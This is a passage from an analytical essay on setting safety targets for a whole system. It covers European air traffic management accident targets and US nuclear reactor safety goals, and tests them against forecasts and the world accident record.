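A later EUROCONTROL draft, *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, derived a target differently. It started from 129 fatal accidents of large Western-built jets worldwide between 1990 and 2002, over 207 million flights. It kept the 65 accidents in categories that ATM can influence, adjusted the rates for safety trends up to 2004, and estimated how much lower each rate would have to be in 2015.

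The target was based on the highest of EUROCONTROL's newer growth scenarios, 5.3% a year, so that the number of accidents would not rise even if traffic grew quickly. Over 11 years, this reduced every rate to 55% of its 2004 level. The most likely scenario, 3.7% a year, would have reduced them to 66%.

The analysts then converted the figure for fatal accidents into one for all accidents and multiplied it by the share that air traffic management (ATM) directly causes. The rates in the table are per 100 million flights.

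| Type of accident | Fatal accidents permitted in 2015 | Accidents of all kinds per fatal accident | Share directly due to ATM | Permitted ATM accidents of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision on a taxiway | 0.19 | 97 | 10% | 2 |
| Collision on a runway | 1.9 | 1.3 | 18% | 0.4 |
| Mid-air collision | 0.55 | 1 | 72% | 0.4 |
| Turbulence from another aircraft | 0.18 | 9 | 7% | 0.1 |
| Flying into the ground under control | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4% | 0.2 |
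| Landing accident | 5.3 | 12 | 1% (assumed) | 0.6 |

The total is 3.7 per 100 million flights, or about 2.5 per 100 million flight hours, which is 1.6 times the ESARR 4 figure. The analysts considered this good agreement, and it is, given the uncertainties. Many of their rates came from one to three events, and they noted that a rate estimated from a single event has a 90% confidence range from about a twentieth of the estimate to five times it.

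Collisions on taxiways make up about half of the total, although only one in 97 is fatal. An ATM system could therefore meet the overall target by preventing taxiway collisions even if its risk of mid-air collisions doubled. Because the target counts every accident equally, it is useful to set limits for each type of accident as well as for the total.

The analysts also criticised their own decision to cut every rate by the same proportion, which they thought very unlikely to be the best way to manage the risk. A precision landing approach uses a ground-based signal to guide the pilot's descent to the runway, while a non-precision approach has no such vertical guidance. In their data, non-precision approaches were only about 8% of the total but accounted for 16 of the 19 cases in which an aircraft flew into the ground on final approach. The estimated European rate of such accidents per approach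 was nearly 60 times as high as for precision approaches. Installing vertical guidance at more runways might therefore save more lives than making already very safe precision approaches 45% safer.

### Dividing the target among hazards

The limit in ESARR 4 applies to all of ATM, including people, procedures and equipment. But ATM providers change one part at a time, such as a radar display or a route, so someone must decide how much of the limit each part may use. EUROCONTROL warned that a provider could unscrupulously split its system into many small ones and let each use the whole limit. If ten projects each used the whole limit, every safety assessment would pass, but the total risk would be ten times the limit.

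Providers had to propose a method for dividing the limit, and national regulators had to approve it. EUROCONTROL did not prescribe a method because there was no reliable model of how individual failures lead to accidents and it wanted to leave designers free to choose. It suggested dividing the limit by phase of flight, type of accident or service, or assuming a maximum number of dangerous hazards.

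*Safety Risk Assessment Process for multi-ANSP changes* (Brüggen) describes a joint scheme from about 2013 for air navigation service providers in Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The scheme's developers calculated accident rates from worldwide accidents between 2000 and 2009 and tightened them by a factor of 1.16, the traffic growth that EUROCONTROL then expected between 2007 and 2018. They assumed that each control unit has 100 hazards, the number British regulators had used for Concorde's failure conditions, and divided the rates equally among the hazards.

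This gives each hazard a limit of one accident in the air per 10 billion flight hours. A unit that handles 500,000 flight hours a year would then have an accident from a particular hazard about once in 20,000 years, which is too rare to check from experience. The developers therefore also set limits for less severe outcomes, assuming fixed ratios between how often each outcome occurs. They allowed the mildest class of incident, such as a small loss of separation that the controller fully corrects, a million times as often as an accident. The same unit may have 50 of these a year from each hazard, which is enough to count. The method works only if the ratios are right, because a hazard that rarely causes small incidents would pass the test even if those incidents often became accidents.

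With 100 hazards at their limits, the total in the air is 1 accident per 100 million flight hours, somewhat stricter than ESARR 4. But the scheme also treats hazards up to ten times above the limit as tolerable. If all 100 were at the top of that range, the total would be more than six times the ESARR 4 figure. Brüggen assumed that only a few hazards would be that high and that many would be well below their limits. This may well be true, but the scheme doesn't enforce it, because it doesn't require anyone to add up the hazards.

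When the scheme's developers included collisions on the ground and converted their limits into ESARR 4's units, the scheme was about four times looser than ESARR 4. They attributed a factor of two of this difference to ESARR 4's traffic forecasts, which had been too high.

### Mid-air collisions and the square of traffic

So far the calculation has treated an accident as something that each flight risks on its own. A mid-air collision requires two aircraft. If ten aircraft share a block of airspace, there are 45 pairs that could collide, and with 20 aircraft there are 190. Doubling the traffic therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In symbols,

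collisions per year = k × p × T²

where T is the traffic, p is the chance that an encounter between two aircraft ends in a collision, and k is a constant that depends on the airspace and its routes. Dividing by T gives the collisions per flight hour, k × p × T, which rises in proportion to traffic even if controllers and pilots are as careful as before.

If traffic doubles, the collision rate per flight hour has to halve to keep the yearly number of collisions constant. Because encounters grow with the square of traffic, the chance of collision per encounter has to fall to a quarter. The ESARR 4 formula already gives the right hourly rate, but denser traffic makes that rate harder to achieve. With 3.6% annual growth for 16 years, the chance of collision per encounter would have to fall to about a third, and with 4.7% growth to less than a quarter.

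The square law assumes that the extra aircraft use the same airspace at the same times. If they use new routes, different altitudes or quieter hours, the number of encounters grows more slowly. Controllers also organise traffic so that aircraft do not meet at random.

British data on near misses suggest that safety improvements can keep up with traffic growth. EUROCONTROL found that the rate of reported near misses involving commercial aircraft in the UK fell by about 4.5% per flight hour each year between 1990 and 2003. If British traffic grew at about 3.7% a year, as European traffic did, the number of near misses stayed almost constant, and the risk per encounter under the square law fell by about 8% a year. Part of the decline may reflect new collision-avoidance equipment and changes in how officials classified events, so it is less certain how much controllers' own work improved.

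Actual collisions are too rare to test this. EUROCONTROL's analysts estimated a European collision rate from the single 26-year interval between two collisions, one over Zagreb in 1976 and the other over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002, when a cargo jet and a Russian airliner collided and 71 people died. The estimate was more than twice the world average, but the analysts decided not to use it because there were too few events.

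#### The North Atlantic

Planners had set collision targets for flights over the North Atlantic long before ESARR 4. Land-based radar did not cover the ocean, so safety depended on the spacing between parallel tracks and how accurately aircraft kept to them. From the 1960s, when airlines wanted the tracks closer together, mathematicians estimated the collision risk for a given spacing and compared it with a target. According to EUROCONTROL's *International and National ATM Safety Assessment Activities* (2003), ICAO had used formal safety targets only for aircraft separation and landing, and had based its other air traffic service rules on expert judgement and experience.

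ICAO's target for en-route systems was 2 fatal accidents per 100 million flight hours in each of the three directions in which aircraft can lose separation (sideways, vertically, and along the track). For systems introduced after 2000, ICAO cut this to 0.5, or 1.5 across all three. That total is almost the same as the ESARR 4 figure, but this is a coincidence, because ICAO's target covers mid-air collisions from all causes, while EUROCONTROL's covers all types of accident to which ATM directly contributes.

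The mathematical models for such targets account for how many aircraft fly near each other on neighbouring tracks, so the estimated risk per hour rises as traffic grows. At some point planners have to improve navigation or stop reducing the spacing to stay within the target. If the hourly risk stays at a fixed target, the expected number of collisions grows in proportion to traffic instead of with its square, so it still doubles when traffic doubles. Cutting the target from 2 to 0.5 offsets a fourfold increase in traffic. Brooker (2004), in *Consistent and up-to-date aviation safety targets*, criticised many aviation targets for being decades old and not aimed at any particular future year.

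#### SESAR

Early plans for SESAR, the European programme that develops new air traffic technology, assumed that safety had to improve with the square of traffic to keep the number of accidents constant. In the mid-2000s the European Commission asked for a system that could handle three times as much traffic and be ten times as safe. Under the square law, tripling traffic produces nine times as many encounters, so making each encounter ten times safer would slightly more than offset the increase.

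SESAR has since described its aim as reducing the risk per flight hour so that the yearly number of fatal accidents with an ATM contribution does not increase, "irrespective of traffic growth". This is close to the ATM 2000+ aim, except that it counts only fatal accidents. SESAR's aim has no fixed rate that could become outdated, but designers still need a traffic forecast to work out their target rate.

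### The forecast and what happened

EUROCONTROL counted 10.1 million flights and 14.7 million flight hours in 2007, when traffic was growing at 5.3% a year. Growth of 3.6% a year after that would have led to about 13.4 million flights in 2015, and growth of 4.7% to about 14.6 million. The actual number was about 9.9 million, fewer than in 2007, because traffic fell after the 2008 financial crisis and recovered slowly. In 2024 there were still fewer than 11 million flights.

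At 2.31 accidents per 100 million flights, 2015 traffic would produce about 0.23 ATM accidents a year. If the target had been based on a forecast of 15 million flights, the policy would have allowed 0.35 a year. The forecasting error made the target stricter than governments had intended. Forecasters could as easily have underestimated traffic, which would have made the target too loose, and the people responsible for meeting it would have had no reason to notice.

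The accident record gives little indication of whether Europe met the target. Air traffic management (ATM) contributed directly to one accident in 2007, but a system exactly on target would have had a 20% chance of at least one that year. Distinguishing a system on target from one twice as dangerous would take well over a decade of accident data.

The target is still cited although it has lost its legal role. The European Union began incorporating EUROCONTROL's safety requirements into its own law in 2005, and Spriggs described ESARR 4 as long obsolete there in a 2017 message. *Quantitative Safety Levels*, an article in the online aviation library SKYbrary, last edited in July 2024, still presents 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ as the target from which states and providers derive their own. That target relies on a traffic forecast for 2015, and unless it is recalculated, it will not keep the number of accidents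 constant once traffic exceeds the forecast.

The current EU rule, Regulation 2017/373, has applied since 2020. A provider that wants to change its ATM system must choose safety criteria for that change and show that the system will be at least as safe afterwards, or justify an exception. The criteria can be a quantified risk or a related measure. Brüggen gives the example of how long tower controllers spend looking down at a screen instead of out of the window. Such a measure is easier to check than a rate of one accident in 65 million hours. Because the rule sets no European total, providers don't need to divide one among themselves, but they can all comply while accidents increase with traffic.

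## American reactors: safety goals per reactor and the risk of a meltdown anywhere

European governments chose a tolerable number of accidents and worked back to a rate per flight hour, whereas American nuclear engineers started with the risk from a single reactor. In 1975 they estimated the chance that one would melt down, and over the next decade regulators, companies and scientific advisers argued about how low that chance should be. Some of them, including a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wanted to start instead from the number of accidents that the whole country would accept.

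### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set out to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people on the study for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over regulation from the AEC, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its report number.

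The team estimated the rate with event trees and fault trees, because American commercial reactors of this kind had run for only about 200 reactor-years in total, with no meltdowns to count. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each later step according to whether the next safety system works. Each path ends with either a safe reactor or melted fuel. Analysts find the chance that a safety system fails with a fault tree, which traces the failure back to pump failures, valve failures and human errors that are common enough for records to exist. The team combined the probabilities along each path to melted fuel and added the results.

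The team estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It expected the country to have 100 reactors by about 1980, so it put the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the United States at 1 in 200 per year. It scaled up its estimates for deadly accidents in the same way.

| Accident | Chance per year, one reactor | Chance per year, 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
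| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

On these figures, about one meltdown in 150 would kill ten or more people soon afterwards. The team used the totals for 100 reactors to compare nuclear power with other national hazards. It found that a nuclear accident with 1,000 early deaths was about as likely as a meteor strike on an American population centre that killed as many. With 1,000 identical reactors instead of 100, the nuclear accident would be ten times as likely as the meteor strike.

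In December 1974 the AEC's regulatory staff, who joined the new NRC the following month, commented on a draft. They questioned the multiplication by 100 because the team had analysed only two plants, Surry 1 and Peach Bottom 2. Companies had designed the 100 reactors between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, a period when the rules changed a lot. The staff listed unusual features of both plants and asked the team to work out whether these biased the result.

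They also objected that the team had used medians, which they thought made the estimates too low by a factor of about two. Suppose experts think a reactor's rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 5,000 per year. The median is the middle value, 1 in 20,000, but the mean is about 1 in 11,500 because the highest rate raises it far more than the lowest rate reduces it. The expected number of accidents per year in a fleet is the mean rate multiplied by the number of reactors. If the same correction applies to the final estimate, the chance of a meltdown among 100 reactors was closer to 1 in 100 per year than 1 in 200.

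The staff also thought the team had dismissed earthquakes too quickly, which would make the estimate too low, and had overstated the chance of burst pipes by a factor of ten or more, which would make it too high. According to the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), the corrections for the final version lowered the estimate only from 6 to 5 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years.

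### A thousand reactors in 2000

In its summary, the team asked how likely a meltdown would be in 2000 if the country had 1,000 reactors. It said that multiplying the rate for one plant by 1,000 would be invalid, because this assumes that the reactors of the next 25 years will be the same as those of 1975. Cars and aircraft had become safer per unit as people built more of them and gained experience, and the plants then under construction already appeared better than the two in the study. The team gave no figure for 2000.

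Multiplying the meltdown rate per reactor by the number of reactors shows how much reactors would have to improve, though the product is not a forecast. At an average rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, a fleet of 1,000 would have a 1 in 20 chance of a meltdown each year. To keep that chance at 1 in 200, the average rate would have to fall to 1 in 200,000, or by about 9% a year for 25 years.

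Better new reactors could not achieve this alone, because the first 100 would still be running. In the table, their rate is assumed to stay at 1 in 20,000, and the rate of the 900 new ones varies.

| Rate of each new reactor | Chance of a meltdown per year, all 1,000 reactors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 36 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 105 |
| 1 in 2 million | 1 in 183 |

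Even if every new reactor were 100 times as safe as the old ones, the total chance of a meltdown would be slightly higher than in 1980. The old reactors alone account for a chance of 1 in 200, so the NRC would have to make them safer too, or close some of them, to lower the total.

Critics doubted that safety would improve by itself. The physicist Amory Lovins and the Scientists' Institute for Public Information called the comparison with other industries "facile and unconvincing", and argued that the number of airliner crashes per flight had stayed about the same. The team replied with a chart showing a clear fall in fatal accidents per take-off or landing on American airlines from 1962 to 1973. Lundberg's figures for the years just before that had shown almost no improvement in the worldwide death rate since 1953. Aviation's record therefore included both stagnation and improvement, and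 nobody could know in 1975 which pattern reactors would follow.

Lovins also suggested that the number of reactors might grow faster than the supply of competent designers, operators and maintenance workers. This is a good objection because fast growth could then raise the accident rate per reactor. The team pointed to the NRC's design reviews, inspections and operator examinations, but examinations that can keep incompetent people out of control rooms don't produce ten times as many competent ones.

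The team replied to both objections that it expected improvement only if regulation and safety research remained effective. Its answer about 2000 therefore describes what the NRC would have to achieve. The NRC would need a target for that improvement, which the team did not supply.

The expected growth never came. The country had only about 100 reactors in 2000, so nobody learned whether safety could have kept pace with a tenfold expansion. Estimates of the rate did not fall either. The experts whom MIT cited in 2003 put it at 1 in 10,000, twice the 1975 figure. Analysts had meanwhile studied more plants and found more ways for them to fail, so the higher estimate does not show that reactors had become more dangerous. But a planner who relied on the 1975 figure and assumed steady improvement would have been too optimistic.

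### Targets that began with the whole programme

Rasmussen's team had left it to society to decide what risk was acceptable. In March 1979 the accident at Three Mile Island melted part of a reactor's core, and the presidential commission that investigated it told the NRC to state its safety aims more clearly. The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), sent it a trial set of goals in 1980, including a rate of large-scale fuel melting below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Industry groups published their own proposals, and those from General Atomic and the Atomic Industrial Forum started from the expected size of the whole American programme.

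General Atomic's engineers sorted accidents by the chance that each would ever happen in the United States. According to the NRC history, they used these categories to decide what a designer had to do about each accident.

| Frequency per reactor-year | Chance that it never happens in the US programme | What the designer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Less than 50% | Prevent any identifiable injury to the public |
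| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 50% to 90% | Build in ways to limit the harm |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 90% to 99% | Study it, and build in protection until research shows that it is insignificant |
| Below 1 in 1 million | More than 99% | Nothing specific |

A fleet of 100 reactors with the usual 40-year licences runs for 4,000 reactor-years, well short of the 7,000 to 10,000 that these percentages imply, so an accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor-year would have a 33% chance of happening rather than an even one. Extending every reactor's life to 80 years doubles the total to 8,000 reactor-years and raises the chance to 55%. Life extensions therefore count towards a limit on the whole programme's risk just as new reactors do, even though the number of reactors and the estimated yearly risk at each plant stay the same.

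The engineers were less certain how much harm to allow. For an accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, they offered two alternative limits, 100 eventual cancer deaths or 0.1. They put the chance of such an accident over the whole programme at about one half, so the choice of limit mattered a great deal.

The Atomic Industrial Forum's limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year was meant to represent one accident like Three Mile Island in several decades. If "several decades" means 30 to 50 years, the limit fits a fleet of 200 to 330 reactors, so the Forum apparently expected the fleet to at least double. With 100 reactors, the same limit allows one such accident per century.

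The Forum also proposed limiting deaths to 0.1 a year for every 1,000 megawatts of capacity, about the output of one large reactor. That permits ten deaths a year from 100 large reactors and 30 from 300. This limit grows with the fleet's capacity, whereas the Forum derived its accident rate from a fixed number of accidents. The difference makes sense because the Forum wanted to limit accidents partly for the stress they cause to people nearby and the money they cost. A larger fleet's extra electricity doesn't make either easier to bear.

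But the Forum didn't want the NRC to require such calculations for licensing individual plants. Instead, the NRC would use typical plants to decide what its general rules should require. A reactor much riskier than the typical one could then comply with every rule and still use up a large part of the national total.

Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, relied more on companies' self-interest. He argued that a company protecting its investment in a plant would often make the plant safer than it needed to be to protect the public. He still wanted the NRC to set requirements for containment buildings and remote sites, because these protect the public but not the plant. Self-interest also fails to protect other companies, because an owner who weighs only the loss of its own plant will ignore what an accident would cost the rest of the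 industry.

The NRC published its own proposal in February 1982. It included the same limit on large-scale core melts as the Forum's, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. One reason for including the limit was that analysts could estimate the chance of a core melt with more confidence than the number of people it would kill. In 1983 the NRC adopted a revised set of goals, including this one, for a two-year trial.

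### A 45% chance in 20 years

During the trial, risk studies of real plants suggested that many did not meet the figure. In 1985 the Commission submitted estimates of core-melt rates, and people inside and outside the NRC began to discuss what those rates implied for the country as a whole. On 11 May 1986, two weeks after the Chernobyl disaster, *Complacency on Nuclear Safety*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, put the chance of a meltdown at one of the 100 American plants in the next 20 years at about 45%.

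The rate per reactor follows from the formula for the chance of at least one accident:

0.45 = 1 − exp(−rate × 100 × 20)

rate = −ln(0.55) ÷ 2,000 = 0.0003

where ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp. This is 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, or about 1 in 3,300. Over 20 years the fleet would have 0.6 meltdowns on average, or one every 33 years. The rate is three times the NRC's trial goal and six times the estimate of Rasmussen's team, which had put the uncertainty of its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

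If every reactor had exactly met the trial goal, the chance of a meltdown in 20 years would still have been 18%. The expected number of meltdowns would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.2.

The article used the 45% figure to argue against deregulation. It accused the NRC of declaring all existing plants acceptably safe and of making a new retrofit rule that put the burden of proof on whoever proposed a safety improvement. It called for a review of each of the 100 plants, stricter standards for operators and new design features. At a rate of 1 in 3,300 per plant per year, which may well sound acceptable for a single plant, a meltdown somewhere in the country by 2006 was almost as likely as not.

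The article also criticised the NRC for refusing improvements that would have halved the risk at the two Indian Point reactors near New York City. If those reactors had average meltdown rates, the improvements would have lowered the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country only from 45% to 44.7%. But far more people lived around Indian Point than around any other American plant, so the improvements would have done much more to reduce expected deaths. Counting meltdowns is therefore a poor way to decide which plants to improve first, because it treats every site alike.

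In August 1985 a correspondent had asked the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, to explain the estimated probabilities. The NRC replied that the chance of even one early death was lower than the chance of a core melt. This agrees with the 1975 study, in which most meltdowns caused no early deaths. If one meltdown in 150 kills ten or more people early, as that study implied, the 45% estimate implies about a 0.4% chance of such an accident in 20 years. That figure does not include the harm from later cancers, abandoned land and the closure of other plants.

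#### How far to trust the average

In May 1990 another correspondent proposed a numerical statement about the chance of a severe core melt in the next decade. The NRC advised "considerable caution" in relying on averages from the 1985 estimates.

The 45% estimate called for caution because analysts had studied only some of the 100 plants, and those might have been unusually risky or unusually safe. One bad plant can also dominate an average. If nine plants have a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a tenth has a rate of 1 in 500, the average is about 1 in 3,400, close to the figure behind the 45%, although nine of the ten plants meet the goal. If those ten plants were typical of the country, multiplying the average by the number of plants would still give the right total, and fixing one plant in ten would remove about two thirds of the risk. If the bad plant was a rare exception, the average would greatly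 overstate the national risk.

ACRS (1985) wrote to Palladino that combining the medians of several studies does not give the median of the whole set, or any other clearly defined quantity. It added that if the uncertainties were too poorly understood for a mean to be meaningful, a median would not help either.

None of this shows that the 45% estimate was too high. No American reactor melted down in the 20 years after the article, but the estimate implied a 55% chance of that outcome. Whether the true chance was 20% or 70%, an official planning for the country's next meltdown would still have needed an estimate.

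### The safety goals of 1986

In August 1986 the NRC issued its final policy statement. It set two goals in words. People should bear no significant additional risk to life and health from nuclear plants, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two numerical objectives supported them:

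- For an average person within 1 mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles of the plant, the risk of death from cancer due to the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Rasmussen's team reported that accidents of all kinds killed about 1 in 1,600 Americans in 1969, so the first objective allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.6 million. The team estimated 17,000 ordinary cancer deaths a year in a population of 10 million, so the second objective allows about 1 in 590,000.

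The NRC chose 1 mile because people that close would face the greatest danger of prompt death from radiation. If nobody lived there, analysts were to assume that one person lived a mile away. For cancer, the NRC reduced the distance from 50 miles in the 1983 version to 10, since most of the significant exposure would happen within 10 miles. This makes the objective stricter for people nearby, because analysts no longer average their risk with that of people much farther away. But it leaves out everyone beyond 10 miles, and a small dose to several million people there could cause many cancers.

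#### The missing core-melt number

The 1986 statement left out the limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for a core melt. The NRC instead promised to pursue reasonable assurance that severe core damage would not happen at any American plant. It also asked its staff to examine a guideline that would limit large releases of radioactive material to 1 in a million per reactor-year.

The health objectives do not fill the gap, because a reactor can meet them and still melt down often. Suppose that a meltdown gives the average person within a mile a 1 in 1,000 chance of prompt death, and the average person within 10 miles a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer. The objectives would permit each reactor to melt down once every 1,600 years on average, so a fleet of 100 such reactors would have a meltdown about every 16 years. Every neighbour would have the protection the NRC promised, but the country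 would repeatedly face evacuations, contaminated buildings and the loss of a plant.

The NRC also dropped a guideline that compared the cost of safety improvements with the radiation dose they prevented. The 1982 version had valued a reduction at $1,000 per person-rem, a unit that adds up the doses of everyone exposed. This guideline did depend on how many people lived near a plant, so it would have justified spending more on a reactor in a crowded area than on the same reactor in a desert.

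In 1985 the ACRS supported the principle that no single issue or type of accident should account for more than about 10% of any numerical objective. This principle, which resembles the shares in aircraft certification, divides a limit for one plant among causes. Neither the committee nor the NRC proposed a way to divide a national limit among plants.

### Bernthal's national limits

Commissioner Frederick Bernthal voted for the policy statement but added his own views. He proposed that severe core damage should happen no more than once in 100 years on average across the United States, and an accident with substantial damage outside the plant no more than once in 1,000 years. He also pointed out that the health objectives would allow a reactor in New York's Central Park.

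These limits are risk budgets, so the rate that each reactor must achieve depends on the number of reactors.

| National limit | Rate per reactor-year, 100 reactors | Rate per reactor-year, 400 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Severe core damage once in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Substantial off-site damage once in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

For the 1986 fleet, Bernthal's limit on core damage is the same as the number the NRC had just left out, and the two differ only if the size of the fleet changes. With 400 reactors, the omitted number would allow severe core damage every 25 years, while Bernthal's limit would still allow it once a century.

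His two limits together allow at most one severe accident in ten to cause substantial damage outside the plant, regardless of the size of the fleet. Meeting this ratio depends mainly on containment buildings. In 1987 the ACRS recommended a similar standard of less than one chance in ten of a large release after a core melt.

Bernthal's limit on off-site damage is looser than the NRC's proposed guideline of 1 in a million, if "substantial damage" and "large release" mean roughly the same thing. At 1 in a million, 100 reactors would have a large release once in 10,000 years on average, and 1,000 reactors would have one every 1,000 years. A strict enough limit per reactor can therefore keep the total low for any fleet that a country is likely to build. But it is hard to show that a reactor meets such a limit. Nobody can confirm a rate of 1 in a million from experience, and even the estimates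 for core melts, which are easier to make, had already differed by a factor of six.

That disagreement determines what a national limit would have meant in 1986. The table treats core melt and severe core damage as the same thing.

| Core-melt rate per reactor-year | Average interval between accidents, 100 reactors | Largest fleet within Bernthal's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (the 1975 study) | 200 years | 200 reactors |
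| 1 in 10,000 (the 1983 trial goal) | 100 years | 100 reactors |
| 1 in 3,300 (implied by the 45% estimate) | 33 years | 33 reactors |

If the 1975 study was right, the country could have doubled its fleet without any safety improvements. If the 45% estimate was right, the existing fleet was already three times over the limit, and the NRC would have had to demand large improvements or close plants. The retrofit rule would have made those improvements harder to impose. This uncertainty is not a reason to prefer a limit per reactor, because officials need the same estimate to check either limit, and the plants in the last row that exceed the national limit also exceed the limit of 1 in 10,000 each.

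Bernthal's limits, like HSE's total for British reactors, don't specify who must act when the fleet grows. After a 101st reactor is added, every owner might have to lower its reactors' accident rate by 1%, or the new reactor's owner might have to pay for improvements at the riskiest plant. The NRC's policy avoids this question because each reactor must meet the same standard regardless of the other reactors. It was also unclear whether a limit should apply per reactor or per site where several reactors share a site.

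The ACRS kept trying to restore a limit on core damage. In 1987 it recommended 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for all but a few existing plants. The commissioners replied in 1990 that such subsidiary objectives could be useful but did not need to be part of the policy statement. In August 1996 the committee asked again, this time for core damage frequency to become a fundamental safety goal (NRC 1998). By January 2001 the NRC had decided not to make preventing severe core damage one of its main goals, even without a number attached. The commissioners also told their staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

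## The world's reactors: what the accident record says about the total

In 1986, estimates of how often an American reactor would melt down differed by a factor of six. Experience can narrow such a range, but only if analysts pool many reactors. A reactor with a true accident rate of 1 in 10,000 a year has a 99.6% chance of running for 40 years without an accident. If the rate is ten times higher, the chance is still 96%, so one reactor's clean record barely helps to tell the two rates apart. The world's 440 or so reactors together accumulate 10,000 reactor-years in about 23 years. In that time they would have one accident on average at the lower rate and ten at the higher one.

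Years without accidents are also evidence about the accident rate, because the chance of having none is exp(−rate × reactor-years). *Science and Its Limits*, an essay from the mid-1980s, applied this to light-water reactors, the most common type, which had run for about 1,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a core melt. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of no core melt in that time would be exp(−1.5), or 22%, so the essay gave 78% confidence that the rate was lower. In general, 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in N per reactor-year requires about 3N reactor-years without an accident, because exp(−3) is 5%.

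### The argument after Chernobyl

In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, S. Islam and K. Lindgren published a note in *Nature* titled "How many reactor accidents will there be?" The simplest estimate divides the number of past accidents by total operating time. The world's reactors had run for about 4,000 reactor-years, with two severe accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, or one per 2,000 reactor-years. At that rate, about 370 reactors running for another 20 years would have nearly four more severe accidents on average, and a 98% chance of at least one.

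Several replies followed in *Nature*, including one by Chow and Oliver. Their own method, set out in *Predicting nuclear incidents* (1988), starts with the engineering estimates in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study and adjusts them using operating experience.

In a simplified example, the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 counts as one accident in 20,000 reactor-years of experience. Adding the two real accidents in 4,000 reactor-years gives three in 24,000, or 1 in 8,000. Someone who trusts the engineers less might count their estimate as only a tenth as much experience, or 0.1 accidents in 2,000 reactor-years, which gives a combined rate of about 1 in 2,900. The result depends heavily on how much weight the estimate deserves, and two accidents are too few to settle that.

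The next 25 years favoured the more cautious estimates. Between Chernobyl and the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, the world's reactors ran for about 10,000 reactor-years without another accident as severe as Three Mile Island. At a rate of 1 in 2,000 reactor-years, five such accidents would have been expected, and the chance of having none was under 1%. At 1 in 8,000, that chance was 29%. Dividing accidents by reactor-years tends to overestimate the rate just after a disaster, because the calculation includes the accident that prompted it but not the accident-free years that may follow.

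### Estimates after Fukushima

Rose and Sweeting repeated the calculation with data to the end of 2011 in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2016). They counted four core melts in power reactors: one near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They treated Fukushima as one accident because the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns there. Four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years is about one per 3,700 reactor-years. Their *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016) gives the rate as 1 in 3,704.

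With so few accidents, chance could easily have produced a misleading count. Rose and Sweeting therefore calculated the range of expected accident counts compatible with seeing four. If the expected number were 1.09, the chance of four or more would be 2.5%, and if it were 10.24, the chance of four or fewer would be 2.5%. Dividing 14,766 by these numbers gives a 95% interval for the rate, from 1 in 13,548 to 1 in 1,442.

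To forecast the next 25 years, they assumed that 443 reactors would keep running at the same rate. That is 443 × 25 = 11,075 reactor-years, or 0.75 times the experience to 2011, so each number of accidents shrinks by the same factor:

- central estimate: 4 × 0.75 = 3.0
- lower end: 1.09 × 0.75 = 0.82
- upper end: 10.24 × 0.75 = 7.7

The interval from 0.82 to 7.7 is for the average number of accidents, and the actual number would vary around it. Even at the lower end, the chance of at least one core melt in 25 years is 56%, and at the central estimate it is 95%.

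*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) tests the nuclear industry's risk calculations against the accident record. Raju counted eight reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. Manufacturers had calculated far lower rates for the designs they were offering to India: about one per 1.4 million reactor-years for the French EPR, one per 2 million for the American AP1000 and one per 10 million for the Russian VVER.

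If every reactor had an accident rate of 1 in 10 million, we would expect about 0.0015 accidents in the whole record. Raju began with no preference among possible rates and used the record to calculate how probable each one was. Even counting Fukushima as a single accident, he put the chance that the rate was 1 in 10 million or lower at about 4 in a trillion trillion. The conclusion held when he allowed for large improvements over time and differences between regions.

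This is overwhelming evidence that past reactors did not have such rates, but nobody had calculated such rates for them. The 1975 estimate for American reactors was 500 times the VVER figure. None of Raju's accidents happened in an EPR or an AP1000, so the record cannot directly refute the figures for those designs and can only cast doubt on the method used to calculate them. The fairest test of that method is to compare the old reactors' accidents with their calculated rates.

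### Which accidents count

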